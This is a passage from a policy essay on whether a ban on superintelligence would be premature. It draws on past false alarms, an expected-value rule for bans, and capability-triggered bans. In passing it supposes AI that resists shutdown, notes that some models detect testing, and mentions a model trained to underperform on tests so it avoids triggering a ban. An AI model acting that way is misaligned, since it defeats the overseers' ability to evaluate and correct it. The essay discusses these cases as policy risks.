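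Other people in the industry think superintelligence is close. In November Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He has a commercial interest in people believing this, but he also warned that humanity might lose control of superintelligence.

If superintelligence is impossible, a ban on it would forgo no benefits. If it is fifty years away, a ban would forgo little for decades. The objection therefore has force only when the ban also stops useful work along the way. For example, the ETC Group's proposed moratorium on all nanotechnology research could have deprived us of the fat particles in mRNA vaccines, but Freitas's narrower one would have stopped almost no useful work.

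Castro and Townhall don't mention grey goo or the colliders. The political scientist John Mueller (2026) does argue from past false alarms in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, but his examples are about war. He quotes Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war. Mueller complains that today's alarmists are harder to prove wrong, because someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction can say after ten uneventful years that he was 90% right. That is a fair criticism of the forecast, but it doesn't show that the 10% is wrong. Mueller also agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, which is a point in favour of a ban.

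One of the old scares is also used to argue against calling a ban premature. A commentary published by RUSI, a defence think tank in London, points out that the Manhattan Project's physicists calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere and found it negligible, while AI scientists have no such result.

### What earlier precautions cost

The earlier alarms led to much less restriction than one might expect:

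| Alarm | What people asked for | What they got | Cost of the precaution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grey goo | A moratorium on foraging replicators (Freitas) or on all nanotechnology research (ETC Group) | Neither | Almost nothing, though Drexler thought the scare held back his own field |
| Burning atmosphere | More calculations and experiments | Calculations before the first test, experiments years after it | Some physicists' time |
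| RHIC | An answer to whether it was safe | A review, with no delay to the collider | Four physicists' time |
| LHC | A halt, or raising the energy in steps | Reviews, and lawsuits that failed | More physicists' time, and legal fees |
| Recombinant DNA | A pause on two kinds of experiment | A seven-month voluntary pause, then strict rules for almost four years | Delays to some research, including work on tumour viruses |
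| AI in 2023 | A six-month pause in training the largest models | No pause | Almost nothing |

The past alarms provide a lot of evidence about false predictions but very little about mistaken bans, because almost nobody imposed a ban. The closest case, the pause on recombinant DNA research, was short, narrow and voluntary. A ban on superintelligence could last for decades, so we can't infer from that pause that it would do little harm.

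Other precautions, such as the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976 and the long resistance to irradiated food, have done harm. The harm from a ban is also easy to underestimate, since nobody can count the patients who would have benefited from a drug that was never invented. Castro is therefore right to worry about what people would lose under a ban, even though the famous false alarms include few examples of such losses.

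### When a ban is worth its cost

A simple rule makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. A ban is worth having if

probability of harm × size of the loss × share of the risk removed > cost of the ban.

Take a probability of 5%, which is about what Laplace's rule gives after 20 harmless alarms. If the ban removes all of the risk, the loss has to be more than 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 times the cost. The table shows how many times larger the loss must be under other assumptions:

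| Probability of harm | Ban removes all the risk | Ban removes half | Ban removes a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| 1% | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose that superintelligence would save a million lives a year by curing diseases, and that a ban would delay it by 20 years. The delay would then lead to 20 million deaths. If the feared disaster would kill all 8 billion people, it would kill 400 times as many. At a 5% probability of disaster, the ban would save more lives than it lost, on average, even if it removed only a tenth of the risk. At 1%, it would have to remove at least a quarter of the risk to make up for the delay, and at 0.1%, even removing all of it would not be enough. These figures are invented, and someone who expects far greater benefits from superintelligence will get a different answer. A writer in Persuasion thinks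 advanced AI could protect us from pandemics and asteroids, and the calculation should count the delay of those benefits too.

How much of the risk a ban would remove may matter as much as how probable the harm is. Castro says China would carry on if the United States stopped, which would leave the danger in place. If a less careful country took the lead as a result, the ban could even increase the risk, and then no potential loss, however large, would justify it. This is a serious objection to a ban in one country, but a much weaker one to an international agreement that countries could verify.

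The usual objection to rules of this kind is that they forbid almost anything if the possible loss is large enough. Kent showed that even a 1 in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth meant 120 expected deaths. If we count everyone who might ever live and put the loss at 10¹⁶ lives, a risk of one in a trillion means 10,000 expected deaths, and such a rule would have forbidden RHIC from starting. The same objection applies to Sanders, who Giella reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* told the Senate that the fears might be misplaced but that he would "rather be safe than sorry". That slogan would have stopped the colliders too, because it ignores both how likely the harm is and what we would give up to avoid it.

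The reply is that the rule needs a probability with some evidence behind it. The 1 in 50 million was an upper limit, and nobody had evidence that the risk was close to it. The one in a trillion could simply be made up. Someone could just as easily make up a one-in-a-trillion chance that the collider's discoveries would one day save everyone, and the two would cancel out.

The 5% figure for AI is a rough judgment, and nobody has derived it from how AI works. But it came from the record of false alarms, so a sceptic who relies on that record can't easily dismiss it as another made-up number. Going by the same record, the risk from the colliders would also have been put at about 5% at first, and arguments from physics then brought it down to almost nothing. There is no comparable argument for AI yet. To show that a ban isn't worth its cost, the sceptic has to supply one, or show that the ban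 would be very expensive or wouldn't work.

### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to control while it is new, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and control has become slow and expensive. The biologists at Asilomar acted early and made rules that turned out stricter than necessary. Governments waited to act on leaded petrol, and it took 96 years from the public warnings of 1925 to get it out of cars everywhere.

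AI already shows signs of the second problem. Townhall warns that a moratorium on data centres, which Sanders also supports, could cause a recession. Nobody would have worried about that ten years ago. According to Phillips (2026) in *Call Me A Radical*, Jeff Bezos unveiled Ergo, an Amazon model that anyone can download and modify, on 1 December. A later law could stop Amazon from distributing it but could hardly recall every copy.

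Waiting for more knowledge makes sense if it will arrive while people can still act on it. That was true of gene splicing, where each harmless experiment justified looser rules. It may not be true of a superintelligence that could prevent people from shutting it down, since they might discover this too late. But acting early also limits what researchers can learn, because they learn how advanced AI fails partly by studying advanced AI. For that reason, Castro wants safety research to proceed alongside more capable systems.

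Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. The Sanders bill does badly by that standard. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) accepts that we may need a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban that only Congress could undo. The Statement does better because it includes conditions for ending the prohibition. Still, scientists might find it hard to agree that a machine is safe when nobody is allowed to build it, so a conditional ban could also become permanent.

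### A ban that waits for evidence

A government could pass a ban now that takes effect only when AI reaches a measured level of ability. This would answer much of the objection that a ban is premature. If LeCun is right that today's models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, they may never reach that level, and the law would do little harm. If he is wrong, the ban would take effect because of something a system had done, and Castro could no longer object that it relied on predictions.

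Some people on both sides of the debate like this approach. Marcus recommends a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Under it, developers could keep building narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier, but before building more intelligent, general and autonomous ones, they would have to show an independent authority that they could control them. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also want companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

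It is hard to choose the level of capability that should trigger a ban. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the Sanders bill would outlaw any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. One such trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the bill's sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research. The bill would therefore ban existing products without waiting for evidence.

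The bill's definition of superintelligence is also loose. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", while the Statement is about AI that significantly outperforms everyone at essentially all of them. The bill's separate pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The number of calculations is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what a system can do, and by outside estimates GPT-4 had already passed this threshold in 2023.

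A high trigger risks coming too late. The length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, has been doubling about every four and a half months. At that rate, if Congress took a year to respond to a warning, the systems would handle tasks about six times as long. The tests are also least reliable for the newest models, some of which can detect when they are being tested. A company might even train a model to do badly on the test to avoid triggering the ban.

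These are good reasons to use several tests, let outsiders run them, and set the trigger well below the level people fear. Persuasion's complaint that nobody can measure intelligence matters less here, because regulators could test particular abilities, such as breaking into computers or doing AI research unaided. But a trigger with a safety margin would stop some harmless systems, and choosing the size of the margin would still require predicting how quickly AI could go from useful to uncontrollable.
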